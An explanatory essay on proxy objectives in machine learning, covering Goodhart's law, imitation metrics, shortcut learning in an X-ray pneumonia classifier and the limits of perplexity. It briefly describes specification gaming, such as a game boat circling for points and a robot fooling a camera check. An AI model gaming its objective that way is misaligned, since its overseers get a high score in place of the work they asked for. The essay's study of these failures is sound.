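# Proxy objectives in machine learning and why imitation is hard to measure

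## Objectives, proxies and what it means to imitate

Machine learning relies on proxy objectives, which are measurable quantities that engineers optimise because they cannot write what they want as a formula. Chatbot designers want sensible, honest answers, and designers of driving systems want safe, considerate driving. But training requires a number, so they use something like the probability a model gave to the next word of a text, or the difference between the system's steering and a human driver's. These proxies often work well enough, though sometimes a system scores well and still fails to do what its designers wanted.

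Imitation is a good case for studying the problem because its aim sounds simple. If a system only has to do what a person does, nobody has to define good driving or good chess. But "what a person does" has several meanings, and anyone measuring resemblance has to choose one.

### How a number trains a system

A machine learning model is a mathematical function that turns an input into an output using a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. In the most common form of training, a program gives the model an example, compares its output with the desired one, and computes a loss, a number that grows as the output gets worse. The program then uses calculus to find the direction in which a small change to each parameter would lower the loss, adjusts every parameter slightly in that direction, and moves on to the next examples. Reinforcement learning uses rewards instead of correct outputs.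 The model acts and receives a reward, and the program changes the parameters so that actions followed by high reward become more likely.

This loop depends on a number that a computer can calculate from data it already holds. The calculation has to be quick because training repeats it so often. If a person spent one minute judging each of a million outputs, the judging would take some 16,700 hours, or about eight years of full-time work. The number also has to arrive frequently, because a single score at the end of a long series of decisions gives little indication of which one to change. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, point out that systems have trouble learning even simple objectives when success takes a long time or many decisions in a row.

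Most human aims meet none of these conditions. A teacher may want pupils who still think clearly at forty, but no formula computes that, and the teacher would have to wait decades to find out, whereas an exam mark is available within days.

Rudner and Toner use the example of a robot that has to move a mug. The intended objective, which they call the ideal specification, is to move the mug from one place to another within a certain time without breaking it or anything else. The training objective, which is the proxy objective, is what the engineers actually program, perhaps a formula that rewards keeping a distance from other objects and subtracts points for slowness or for putting the mug in the wrong place. If the engineers then run the trained robot a hundred times and count how often the mug ends up on the right spot within ten seconds, that count is an evaluation metric, a number for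 judging the system after training. This metric doesn't account for spills, so a robot that spills half the tea from a mug every time can still get a perfect score.

A metric can easily become a proxy objective. If the engineers train twenty versions of the robot and keep the one with the highest count, the count is now a proxy objective as well as a metric, even though the training program never adjusted a parameter to raise it.

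Rudner and Toner add the term "revealed specification" for what the system does once it is in use. A poor proxy becomes apparent in this behaviour, as when a boat in a racing game circled a harbour collecting points instead of finishing the race.

### Goodhart's law

Economists and social scientists described the difficulty long before it became a concern in machine learning. The best-known statement comes from Charles Goodhart, a British economist who joined the Bank of England in 1968 and tells the story in a memoir, *Whither Now?* (1997). The Bank wanted to know whether it could predict the public's demand for money from incomes and interest rates. Goodhart and colleagues estimated the relationship for Britain in 1970 and found it quite stable. The Bank then used this as one argument for lifting its direct limits on bank lending, since a stable relationship would let it control the quantity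 of money through interest rates alone.

The limits ended in 1971. In 1972 and 1973 broad money, a measure that includes interest-bearing bank deposits, grew far faster than incomes and interest rates could explain, and the relationship broke down within a couple of years of being estimated. Critics blamed lax monetary policy, but Goodhart attributes much of the breakdown to the rule change itself. Banks were now free to compete for deposits, and they offered such attractive rates that some borrowers could arguably profit by depositing the money they had borrowed. The data from before the change contained no examples of this.

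Similar relationships failed in most developed countries in those years. Goodhart was intrigued that the worst failure almost always involved the definition of money that the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator. In Britain, the relationship for narrow money, which the Bank had not chosen as its main measure, held up. This evidence is only suggestive, because it comes from a few years in which much else was changing.

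Goodhart made the observation in what the memoir calls a "jocular footnote" for a conference that the Reserve Bank of Australia held in Sydney in July 1975. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) reproduces the original wording, in which a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. In the memoir's version, which drops "tend to", the regularity collapses whenever a government relies on it.

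The American social scientist Donald Campbell reached a similar view independently, and arguably earlier. Campbell's law holds that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it becomes, and the more it distorts the process it was meant to monitor. The usual source is *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (Campbell, 1976). Campbell presented a version of it in Hungary in May 1974, fourteen months before the Sydney conference.

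The sentence that most people now quote as Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. Her paper on the auditing of British universities, *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), says: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Strathern was tightening a line that Keith Hoskin had written a year earlier. Her wording is easy to apply in other fields because it mentions neither money nor statistics. It also leaves out Goodhart's hedge, and taken literally it is too strong. Plenty of measures stay useful after they become targets, and a machine learning system would not work at all if it weren't trained on some measure. Manheim and Garrabrant's description fits machine learning better. They say that a metric helps to improve a system up to a point, after which further optimisation achieves nothing or does harm, and they distinguish several ways this can happen.

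The economics also differs from the engineering in that people respond to the measure. In Goodhart's case banks change their business, and in Campbell's officials manipulate their figures. Training needs no such motive, because the program keeps any parameter change that improves the number, including any that exploit a gap between the number and the aim.

A number may be a bad measure even before anyone optimises it, a problem that Goodhart's law doesn't cover. Rudner and Toner describe a tool that Amazon built to rate job applicants from one to five stars. Amazon's engineers trained it on the résumés of people the company had hired in the past, and it learned to mark down résumés containing words such as "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". How far Amazon used the tool is unclear. Resemblance to past hires was an unsound measure of a strong candidate from the start, because a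 model that predicted the company's past choices perfectly would also have reproduced their bias. Optimising less strongly for that resemblance would not have made it a sound measure.

By contrast, the relationship in the demand for money held in the data until the Bank began to rely on it. The same thing can happen with the mug if a camera checks whether it is on its spot. With an ordinary clumsy robot, the image nearly always matches the mug's actual position, so the camera is a valid measure. But a robot trained hard enough to pass the camera check may end up holding the mug in the air between the lens and the spot, so that it appears to be in place.

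An invalid metric and one broken by optimisation can both give high scores to bad behaviour, so telling them apart requires evidence from before the optimisation. If the metric ranks lightly trained systems in roughly the order that careful human judges would, and stops doing so as training goes on, then optimisation pressure broke it. If it never ranked them properly, it was invalid from the start. An invalid metric needs replacing, while one that was valid before optimisation may only need less pressure or better protection. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) treats finding metrics closer to the true goal and preventing people from gaming existing metrics as two connected problems.

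### What counts as a copy

A pupil imitating a dance teacher has to reproduce the steps and the path across the floor, not just end up at the same spot. Someone imitating a person painting a wall only has to cover the wall, and can make the strokes in a different order or use a wider brush. Reproducing every arm movement while out of reach of the wall would be a failure. Both examples come from Alissandrakis, Nehaniv and Dautenhahn, in *Learning How to Do Things with Imitation* (2000), an early study of imitation between artificial agents. They add that paint on the floor spoils the result even when the wall is perfect.

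In a companion piece, Nehaniv and Dautenhahn, in *The Correspondence Problem in Social Learning*, put such cases into a general form. An observer cuts the demonstrator's behaviour into k pieces, each consisting of an action and the state of the world that follows from it, and pairs them with the imitator's actions and states. An error measure, d, gives the distance between the two at each piece, and the imitator tries to make the sum small:

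total mismatch = d(piece 1) + d(piece 2) + … + d(piece k)

Even deciding which body parts correspond involves a choice. If someone facing you raises their left arm, you might copy them by raising your left arm or by raising your right, as a mirror image would. In Louis Herman's experiments, dolphins copying human trainers used their pectoral fins to match waving forearms and their tails to match raised legs. This pairing seems reasonable, but anatomy doesn't require it.

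The kind of imitation then depends on d and k. When d compares only actions, a low total means the imitator has mimicked the demonstrator movement for movement. When d compares only states, the imitator can reach those states by any means, and with k = 1 only the end result matters. With more pieces, the imitator has to follow the demonstrator's path. Nehaniv and Dautenhahn accept that whether two behaviours match is therefore largely up to the observer.

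Some researchers require more than matching behaviour. Schaal (1999), reviewing work on infants and animals, reports a standard under which true imitation occurs only if the behaviour is new to the imitator and the imitator uses the demonstrator's strategy to achieve the same goal. Strategy is hard to observe from outside. Nehaniv and Dautenhahn mention schoolchildren who learn subtraction by watching a teacher and then solve new problems correctly. Their answers and written steps match the teacher's, but they may not understand why the procedure works.

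Alissandrakis and colleagues built a small simulation, the "chess world", to see how the choice of measure affects imitation. A Queen makes a series of moves on an otherwise empty board. Another piece starts from the same square and has to imitate the Queen using only its own legal moves. The program turns the Queen's moves into a list of squares to reach, called sub-goals. For each sub-goal in turn, it repeatedly picks the move that brings the imitating piece closest, until the piece arrives or no single move brings it closer.

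The experimenters varied the sub-goals and the definition of "closest". The sub-goals could be the final square alone, the square at the end of each of the Queen's moves, or every square along the way. "Closest" could refer to the straight-line distance, the sum of the horizontal and vertical distances, or the larger of the two.

A King imitating the Queen leaves a trail much like hers when the program adds the horizontal and vertical distances to each sub-goal, but wanders off her trail when it counts only the larger distance. For example, if a sub-goal is three squares east, a step due east leaves distances of 2 and 0, while a diagonal step leaves 2 and 1. The sums are 2 and 3, so the King goes straight when the distances are added. The larger distance is 2 after either step, so the diagonal is just as good when only that distance counts. The King reaches every sub-goal either way, so both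 imitations are faultless by the program's own measure.

The choice of distance measure can determine whether a Rook moves at all. When the sub-goal lies exactly on a diagonal from the Rook, one move can shorten the horizontal or the vertical distance, but not both. If the program measures distance by the larger of the two, the distance stays the same and the program stops, while under either of the other measures the Rook moves.

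The choice of sub-goals mattered as much. When the final square was the only sub-goal, the Rook skipped parts of the route that it followed when each of the Queen's stops was a sub-goal. A Bishop could not reach the final square because the square was the wrong colour, so it would have failed if that had been the only sub-goal. But Alissandrakis and colleagues judged that the Bishop did well, since it visited every square of its own colour along the Queen's path.

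The chess world is a toy setting. The imitators see everything perfectly, and the program never looks more than one move ahead, which explains some of the failures. A Knight can reach a neighbouring square in three moves, but the program misses this route because the Knight must first move farther from its target. A follow-up paper, *Imitation With ALICE* (Alissandrakis, Nehaniv and Dautenhahn, 2002), added a mechanism that searches a piece's past moves for such sequences. Better search does not resolve the King's case, because someone still has to decide whether its detour is a defect, and that can't be determined from geometry. Every metric of imitation includes a similar judgement about which differences matter.

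### Measuring a spread of choices

The same person may also act differently in the same situation on different days, and a good copy might have to choose each action as often as the person does. Imitation learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems on demonstrations, allows for this by defining a policy as a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. *A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics* (Gavenski, Meneguzzi and colleagues, 2024) describes the basic task as minimising a loss between the teacher's policy and the learner's, summed over the situations in the teacher's recordings. Nobody can observe a human teacher's policy directly, so the learner has to work from recorded pairs of situations and actions. Behavioural cloning, the simplest method, trains a policy on these pairs to predict the teacher's next action.

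Suppose a person drinks tea on 70% of mornings and coffee on the rest. A simple way to score a model that imitates this person is to count how often their choices match. A model that always picks tea matches 70% of the time. A model that picks tea with 70% probability, independently each morning, varies as the person does but matches only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), so the score favours the model that always picks tea.

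Log-likelihood avoids this. It is the sum, over all occasions, of the logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened, and higher values mean better prediction. Suppose the person has tea on seven mornings out of ten and coffee on the other three. A model that gives tea a probability of 50% every day scores ln 0.5, or about −0.69, each morning and −6.93 in total. A model that gives tea 70% scores 7 × ln 0.7 + 3 × ln 0.3, or about −6.11, which is better. The model that is certain of tea gives coffee a probability of zero, so its score falls to minus infinity the first time the person has coffee.

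The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far a model's probabilities lie from the true ones. For each possible outcome, take the logarithm of the true probability divided by the model's, weight it by the true probability, and add up the results. For the model that says 50%:

0.7 × ln(0.7 / 0.5) + 0.3 × ln(0.3 / 0.5) ≈ 0.236 − 0.153 ≈ 0.08 nats

A nat is the unit used with natural logarithms. The result is also the average log-likelihood per morning that the model loses by assigning a probability of 50% when the true probability is 70%, so raising the model's expected log-likelihood is equivalent to lowering its divergence from the person. The divergence is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical.

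The divergence is not symmetrical, however. Measured from the person to the model that always picks tea, it is infinite, because the person sometimes picks something the model never does. Measured from that model to the person, it is only about 0.36 nats, because the person also picks tea, though less often. The direction therefore determines which kind of error is penalized more heavily.

A divergence of zero also doesn't guarantee that the model has captured the person's reasons. Suppose this person drinks tea on every cold morning and coffee on every warm one, and 70% of mornings are cold. A model that predicts a 70% chance of tea every day has a divergence of zero over the year as a whole. Comparing the two separately on cold and warm mornings gives an average divergence of about 0.61 nats, but this requires a record of which mornings were cold.

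## Classification accuracy: correct labels for the wrong reasons

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories. Its accuracy is the share of inputs for which its answer matches the recorded answer, called the label. The label is usually meant to be the truth about the input, but it can also be a person's choice, as when researchers count how often a chess program picks the move a human player made.

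Accuracy treats all errors alike. Among 3,807 chest X-rays from a patient network in Indiana, only 39 carry the label "pneumonia", so a program that labeled every X-ray "no pneumonia" would be 99% accurate but useless. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, set a classifier to catch about 95% of cases, as a screening tool might. It found 38 of the 39 Indiana cases, but with so many false alarms that its accuracy was 24%. Choosing between the two programs depends on how harmful a missed case is compared with a false alarm, which accuracy doesn't measure. Accuracy also doesn't depend on the evidence behind a label, so a correct label counts even if the classifier used nothing in the lungs to choose it.

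### ImageNet and its labels

The best-known accuracy figures come from ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. Engineers usually train a network on it by raising the log-likelihood of the correct labels, then measure accuracy on photographs they held back. Because researchers keep the designs that score best, accuracy has long been a proxy objective as well as a metric. Rudner and Toner describe a model with few errors on a given set of images as a substitute for one that classifies any image correctly.

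ImageNet's labels are also flawed. Each photograph has only one label, even if it shows several objects, so a network can correctly name something in the picture and still be marked wrong. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, used a relabelled version that allows several answers. The researchers who made that version had spent a year measuring how well five people did on most of the test photographs. Of the hundreds of networks Linsley and colleagues compared, 111 scored within the human range and four scored above it. A score above the human level is harder to interpret on the original labels. Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, point out that these labels are noisy, and think it just as likely that recent gains come partly from quirks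 of the dataset.

### How a pneumonia classifier learned the hospital

Relying on such quirks is called shortcut learning. A shortcut is a feature that correlates with the right answer in the available data but that the designers didn't intend the model to use. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) argue that many of deep learning's problems are symptoms of shortcut learning.

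The pneumonia classifier shows how a shortcut arises. Zech and colleagues trained it on X-rays from two hospital systems, Mount Sinai in New York and the Clinical Center of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the images were labeled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the NIH. Some of the difference is probably because many Mount Sinai patients were too ill to travel to the radiology department, but more of it is probably due to how the images were labeled. Software extracted the labels from radiologists' written reports, and at Mount Sinai it counted pneumonia even when the radiologist had mentioned it only as a possibility.

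With rates this far apart, knowing the hospital is enough for a good score. The study's main metric was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a classifier ranks a random image with pneumonia above a random image without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose a rule ignores the image and ranks every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient. About 91% of the pneumonia images come from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the others come from the NIH, so the rule ranks 0.91 × 0.80, or 73%, of the pairs correctly. In another 25% of pairs, both images come from the same hospital, and these ties count half. The rule's AUC is therefore about 0.86, and Zech and colleagues measured 0.861.

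The classifier could use this rule only if it could tell the hospitals apart, which was easy. A second network, trained to name the hospital, was right for more than 99.9% of the images from both systems. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark left or right, but the network could identify the hospital without it. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 patches, an average of about 36 patches were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty.

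To test whether a classifier would exploit the difference, Zech and colleagues built artificial training sets with 10,000 patients from each hospital system. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% and varied only how the cases were split between the two systems. They tested each classifier on new images from the same systems and on the Indiana images, which were not used in training.

| Pneumonia rate in the training data | AUC, same two systems | AUC, Indiana |
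|---|---|---|
| Natural mix, all images | 0.931 | 0.815 |
| 5% at both | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| Mount Sinai 9%, NIH 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| Mount Sinai 9.9%, NIH 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| NIH 9.9%, Mount Sinai 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When knowing which hospital an X-ray came from gave no information about the disease, the classifier did about equally well on internal test data and on external data from Indiana. The more informative the hospital was, the better the classifier scored on internal data, but its score on the Indiana data did not improve. This pattern is stronger evidence of a shortcut than a drop on new data alone, which can have many causes. *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024) reports such a drop for a COVID-19 classifier, whose AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.67 on a second set of X-rays from the same institution.

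The classifier trained on the natural mix had some value. At Indiana it scored 0.815, compared with 0.756 and 0.725 for classifiers trained on one hospital system alone, although with 39 cases these estimates are rough. But its pooled score of 0.931 was misleading. The same classifier scored only 0.805 and 0.733 on the two systems separately, so much of the pooled score came from telling the systems apart. The pooled score was not a valid measure of how well the classifier read lungs, because a rule that used no images could reach 0.861.

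Testing at an outside hospital exposes this shortcut but would miss others. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, and the tube often appears in X-rays labelled with that condition. A classifier that detects tubes could do well at every hospital that treats its patients this way, but fail on emergency patients who don't have a tube yet.

### Comparing errors

Researchers can rarely test for a shortcut until they have guessed what it is. A more general check is to compare a classifier's errors with people's, since two observers who recognise objects in the same way should find the same images hard. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, measure this "error consistency" with Cohen's kappa, a statistic that social scientists use for agreement between raters. They record only whether each observer got each image right or wrong.

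Accurate observers agree often by chance, so kappa subtracts that agreement first. For two observers with accuracies p and q whose errors are unrelated:

expected agreement = p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q)

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

By chance, two observers who are each 90% accurate will both be right on 81% of images and both wrong on 1%, so they will agree on 82%. Kappa is 0 if they agree on 82% and 1 if they make identical errors. If each makes ten errors in 100 images and five of these fall on the same images, they agree on 90 images, and kappa is 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44.

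Kappa is a coarse measure because it counts two wrong answers as agreement even when they differ, as when a person mistakes a cat for a dog and a network mistakes it for a truck. Geirhos and colleagues therefore treat similar errors as necessary but not sufficient for a similar strategy.

The study compared ten people with sixteen networks trained on ImageNet. Each image appeared for a fifth of a second, and the people chose among 16 categories. Some images combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. On these, kappa averaged 0.331 between pairs of people. It was 0.068 between people and ResNet-50, a widely used network, and 0.080 between people and AlexNet, a much less accurate network from 2012. Years of rising ImageNet accuracy had brought the networks no closer to people on this test. On silhouettes, however, the more accurate networks made errors somewhat more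 like people's.

The gap has since narrowed. For example, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, took a network with a kappa of 0.28 on a large set of distorted images, where people reach 0.43 with one another. Blurring the images before the network classified them raised its kappa to 0.37 without retraining. Their explanation is that people who see an image for only a fifth of a second take in little fine detail, so the blur gives the network roughly the same information. They chose the amount of blur by its score on this same benchmark, which could have inflated the result, but a filter based on separate measurements of human eyesight did almost as well, at 0.365.

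The blur also lowered the network's accuracy from 78% to 72%, which is the human average. Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable. A perfect classifier agrees with a 90% accurate person on 90% of images, which is the agreement expected by chance, so its kappa is 0. On this benchmark the highest possible kappa is 0.674, at an accuracy of 67%, and the limit falls towards zero as accuracy approaches 100%. A low kappa is therefore little evidence about the methods of a classifier that is far more accurate than people.

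Some recent commercial models are more accurate than people and also err where people do. *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) tested 45 models on 80 of the silhouettes for which Geirhos and colleagues had human answers. People named 71.9% correctly, and 34 models did better. Four of these also reached the kappa between people, 0.489: three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which scored highest at 0.589. Its successor, Claude Opus 4.7, was more accurate (81% against 78%) but had a kappa of only 0.329. Each score is uncertain because the test used only 80 images, and models that resembled people on silhouettes often did not when grouping colours or objects. On distorted images, *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) still found that people agree more with one another than with almost any model.

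### Comparing attention and brain activity

Two observers can also make the same errors while relying on different parts of an image. Fel and colleagues compared the parts that people and 84 networks rely on. Their human data came from an online game in which players revealed the regions of a picture that would help a partner recognise the object. For each network, they mapped how strongly a small change to each pixel would affect the network's answer. They then correlated this map with the human one and expressed the result as a percentage of the agreement between people.

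The network closest to people reached 38%. The most accurate, ConvNext, labelled 85.8% of ImageNet photographs correctly but reached only 22%, no more than a network with 63% accuracy. People favoured faces and working parts, such as the blade of a shovel, while networks made more use of the background. The 38% and 22% figures should be read with some caution, because people also tend to click near the middle of a picture. One average human map, applied to every picture, did at least as well as half the networks.

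Fel and colleagues then trained networks with an added penalty for departing from the human maps. One network's agreement with the maps rose from 28.7% to 72.6%, and its accuracy improved too. The higher agreement was expected because the maps had become part of the training objective. The retrained networks also responded more like people on a task outside their training, which is a better sign. The task was to decide in about half a second whether a partly hidden picture showed an animal.

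Neuroscientists had a further reason to care about accuracy, because in the early 2010s networks that classified objects better also better predicted the activity of neurons in the inferotemporal cortex, a region that primates use to recognise objects. *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2023) tested 135 networks against recordings from two monkeys and found the reverse among modern networks. A network with 74.3% accuracy on ImageNet predicted the neurons as well as one with 84.9%, and the best fit to the neurons declined as accuracy rose. Each monkey had seen only 14 images, but a larger comparison that Linsley and colleagues published in 2025 found the same pattern. Fit improved until accuracy reached about 70%, when the best networks explained roughly half of the variation in the neurons' responses, and then it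 fell.

Accuracy did track the fit to neurons among the weaker networks, so optimisation seems to have broken a valid measure. But the newer networks also differ in design and training data, which could explain the change. *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (Gokce and Schrimpf, 2024) reports that, across more than 600 networks trained under controlled conditions, the fit levelled off at about 0.48 on a scale where 1 is the maximum. The type of curve used in that analysis can flatten but cannot turn down, so it would not reveal a modest decline. Accuracy is clearly no longer a useful guide to brain-like processing among the most accurate networks, but it is still unknown whether pursuing it makes networks less brain-like.

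Gokce and Schrimpf's results for behaviour were more hopeful. As networks and datasets grew, the networks' confusions between objects became more like those of primates. Their curve approaches a perfect match, but so slowly that halving the remaining gap would take about 100,000 times as much computation.

### When correct labels are enough

Many users of a classifier don't need it to see as people do. Someone sorting holiday photographs wants the dogs in one folder and doesn't care how the classifier identifies them. Accuracy has been a productive target for such work. Rudner and Toner count image classification among the tasks that advanced quickly because a good enough proxy was easy to find. Geirhos and colleagues, despite their criticism, credit accuracy comparisons with much of the progress in deep learning. They also cite a strong relationship between a network's ImageNet accuracy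 and its performance once engineers adapt it to other tasks, which suggests that the gains are not only quirks of one dataset.

It can even be an advantage for a classifier to make different errors from a person. Suppose a doctor and a classifier each miss 10% of cases. If their misses are unrelated, both miss only 1% of cases, but if their misses are identical, the classifier catches none of the cases the doctor missed. A hospital that wants a second reader should therefore prefer a classifier with low error consistency with its doctors.

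This defence holds only if the labels stay correct where people use the classifier. The pneumonia classifier failed that standard because its ability to tell two hospitals apart did not help at a third. A hospital that wants only correct labels still has to test a classifier on its own patients. It also has to check the results separately for patients who have not yet been treated, since a classifier that detects chest tubes could pass the first test.

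## Perplexity: predicting text and producing it

Most sentences can continue in many ways. After "She opened the", a writer might put "door", "letter" or "meeting", so counting only exact matches would mark many sensible predictions wrong. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, therefore train on log-likelihood. Researchers usually report it as perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model was, on average, about each piece of a text.

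These pieces are called tokens, and each is a word or part of a word. A language model works through a text from left to right and gives every possible next token a probability. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood per token:

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n)

Here p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first token in the text, and so on. Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a short sentence probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/16. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39, 0.69 and 2.77, which average 1.39, and the exponential of 1.39 is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had four equally likely tokens to choose from at each step. Lower perplexity is better, and a model that predicted every token correctly with certainty would score 1. Engineers often skip the exponential and quote the average, which they call the loss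 or log-perplexity.

Next-token prediction has large advantages as a training signal. The text itself supplies the correct answer for every token, so nobody has to label anything. The signal is also gradual, because raising the probability of the right token from 1% to 2% already improves the score. The task is also broad. For example, a model predicts what follows "17 × 23 =" best if it can multiply. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, describes most of modern AI as ways of harnessing the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. Pachocki also calls the predictor a compressor, since a model that predicts a text well can be used to store it in fewer bits.

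Loss is unusually easy to forecast. Jared Kaplan and colleagues found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that loss falls along a smooth curve as models, datasets and computing power grow. Engineers can therefore use small training runs to estimate how well a much larger model will predict text.

Models with lower loss have also been more capable. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), Pachocki puts the log-perplexity of GPT-3.5 at about 0.99 and of GPT-4 at about 0.91, and reports that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell only from about 2.7 to 2.1 across the three models. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that no one had predicted which abilities would appear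 at which loss.

### Good predictions and bad samples

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that people wrote. It is a weak indicator of how well the model writes, because a model can be far better at one than the other. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge made this argument for images in *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (2015), and it also applies to text.

Take a good language model and build a second one from it. Before each document, the second model makes a random choice. With a probability of 1% it lets the good model write the document, and with a probability of 99% it produces random tokens. If the good model gives a document probability p and the noise gives it probability q, then

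ln(0.01p + 0.99q) ≥ ln(0.01p) = ln p − ln 100

The mixture therefore loses at most ln 100, or about 4.6 nats, on any document. Over 1,000 tokens that is 0.0046 nats per token, which raises a perplexity of 10 to about 10.05. The difference in scores is hardly noticeable, although 99 of every 100 documents from the mixture are gibberish. In the small images that Theis and colleagues discuss, 32 pixels on each side, competing models can differ by thousands of nats, so a difference of 4.6 is negligible.

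The loss is small only because it is averaged over a long document. In a ten-token message, the same 4.6 nats could raise perplexity from 10 to almost 16. If the random choice came before every token instead of every document, perplexity could rise to about 1,000.

Ordinary training can produce a model that has low perplexity but often writes nonsense. Suppose a model at each step gives 2% of its probability to tokens that make no sense in context, and otherwise predicts as well as a model with a perplexity of 10. Its perplexity is only 10.2, but if it writes 200-token passages by sampling from its own probabilities, about 98% of them will contain at least one nonsensical token. This happens because the KL divergence is asymmetric, so training on likelihood only lightly penalises a model for giving some probability to text that nobody writes.

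Theis and colleagues do not conclude that likelihood is a bad measure. Their mixture would still do well at many tasks, because the input shows which component to rely on. Suppose the noise picks evenly among 50,000 tokens, while the good model gives a typical human token a probability of 1 in 10. A single token from a person then favours the good model by 5,000 to 1. Combined with the initial odds of 99 to 1 against the good model, this gives odds of about 50 to 1 in its favour, and a second token raises them to about 250,000 to 1. So the mixture would continue a person's sentence almost as well as the good model alone, and would fail only when it had to start from nothing. Perplexity is therefore a sound measure of how well a model continues human text, but not of how well it writes without any.

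The opposite case is a model with excellent samples and terrible likelihood. An example is a program that stores a million human documents and prints one at random. Every sample is real human writing, but the program assigns zero probability to any document it has not stored, so its perplexity on new text is infinite. Perplexity stays very high even if the program replaces 1% of tokens with random ones from a vocabulary of 50,000. Its loss is then about 15.4 nats on each token where a new document differs from the stored one, compared with an average of 2.3 nats per token for a model with a perplexity of 10.

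Memorisation is hard to detect by comparing images. Researchers used to print each generated image beside the most similar training image to show that the model had not copied it. Theis and colleagues found that shifting a training image by two pixels, a barely visible change, could make a different training image the closest match, so a model that stored slightly shifted copies could pass the check.

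Samples also cannot stand in for likelihood when the likelihood is hard to compute. A common substitute at the time, the Parzen window estimate, placed a small bell curve around each of a model's samples and measured how much probability these curves gave to the test images. On a standard set of handwritten digits, samples from the true distribution scored 243 nats, while a simple clustering method scored 313. The estimate ranked a crude model above the true distribution, so it was invalid even before anyone optimised it.

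Likelihood and sample quality can still be correlated among similar models. Theis and colleagues cite a 2013 experiment in which models with better likelihoods were also better at fooling people with small image patches. But all of those models were trained to maximize likelihood, and the correlation may not hold among models trained in other ways. Among recent image generators, it seems to be slightly reversed. *Information Theoretic Learning for Diffusion Models with Warm Start* (2025) reports that models with better likelihoods often do slightly worse on the Fréchet inception distance, a standard measure of visual realism.

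### Why the most probable text is not typical

A model's output also depends on how a program picks tokens from the model's probabilities. If the program always picks the most probable text, the result is unlike anything people write.

The tea drinker from the first section shows why. If this person has tea on 70% of mornings, independently each day, the most probable record of ten mornings is ten teas, with a probability of 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8%. Any particular record with seven teas and three coffees has a probability of 0.2%, but there are 120 such records, and their combined probability is 27%. A program that always produced the most probable record would never include coffee, which appears in 97% of real ten-day records.

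Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, found the same effect in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. They had it continue the openings of web pages. One method, greedy decoding, takes the most probable token at each step. Another, beam search, keeps several candidate texts going to find one with a high overall probability. Both produced dull passages that fell into loops, and nearly three quarters of the greedy continuations repeated themselves. The loops persist because each repetition of a phrase makes the model give a higher probability to the next one.

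Perplexity here measures how poorly a fixed model predicts a given text. GPT-2's perplexity was about 12 on the human continuations and about 1.5 on the beam-search continuations. People often write things that a model predicts fairly poorly, perhaps because there is little point in telling readers what they could have guessed.

Drawing tokens at random according to the model's probabilities avoids the loops but occasionally produces the nonsense described above. Holtzman and colleagues proposed a compromise called nucleus sampling, in which the program draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to, say, 95%. Text made this way had a perplexity of about 13, close to the human figure, and rarely looped. Anyone who builds a chess program to play like people faces the same choice between the most probable option and a random draw.

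### Measuring the gap between human and model text

Matching the perplexity of human text is a weak test of resemblance, because a passage that mixed clichés with gibberish could average out to the same perplexity. Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) designed *MAUVE* to compare whole collections of text. A language model turns each passage, human or machine-written, into a list of numbers that reflects its content and style. A clustering program then groups passages with similar numbers, and MAUVE compares the share of human passages in each group with the share of machine passages.

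A direct KL divergence between the two sets of shares would be infinite whenever a group contained human passages but no machine ones. MAUVE avoids this by measuring how far each set lies from blends of the two, ranging from almost all human to almost all machine, and plotting the results as a curve. The score is the area under the curve, which reaches 1 when the two sets of shares are identical. It falls both when the model writes what people would not and when it leaves out what they would write. In tests with GPT-2 and similar models, MAUVE agreed with human judgements better than earlier measures did.

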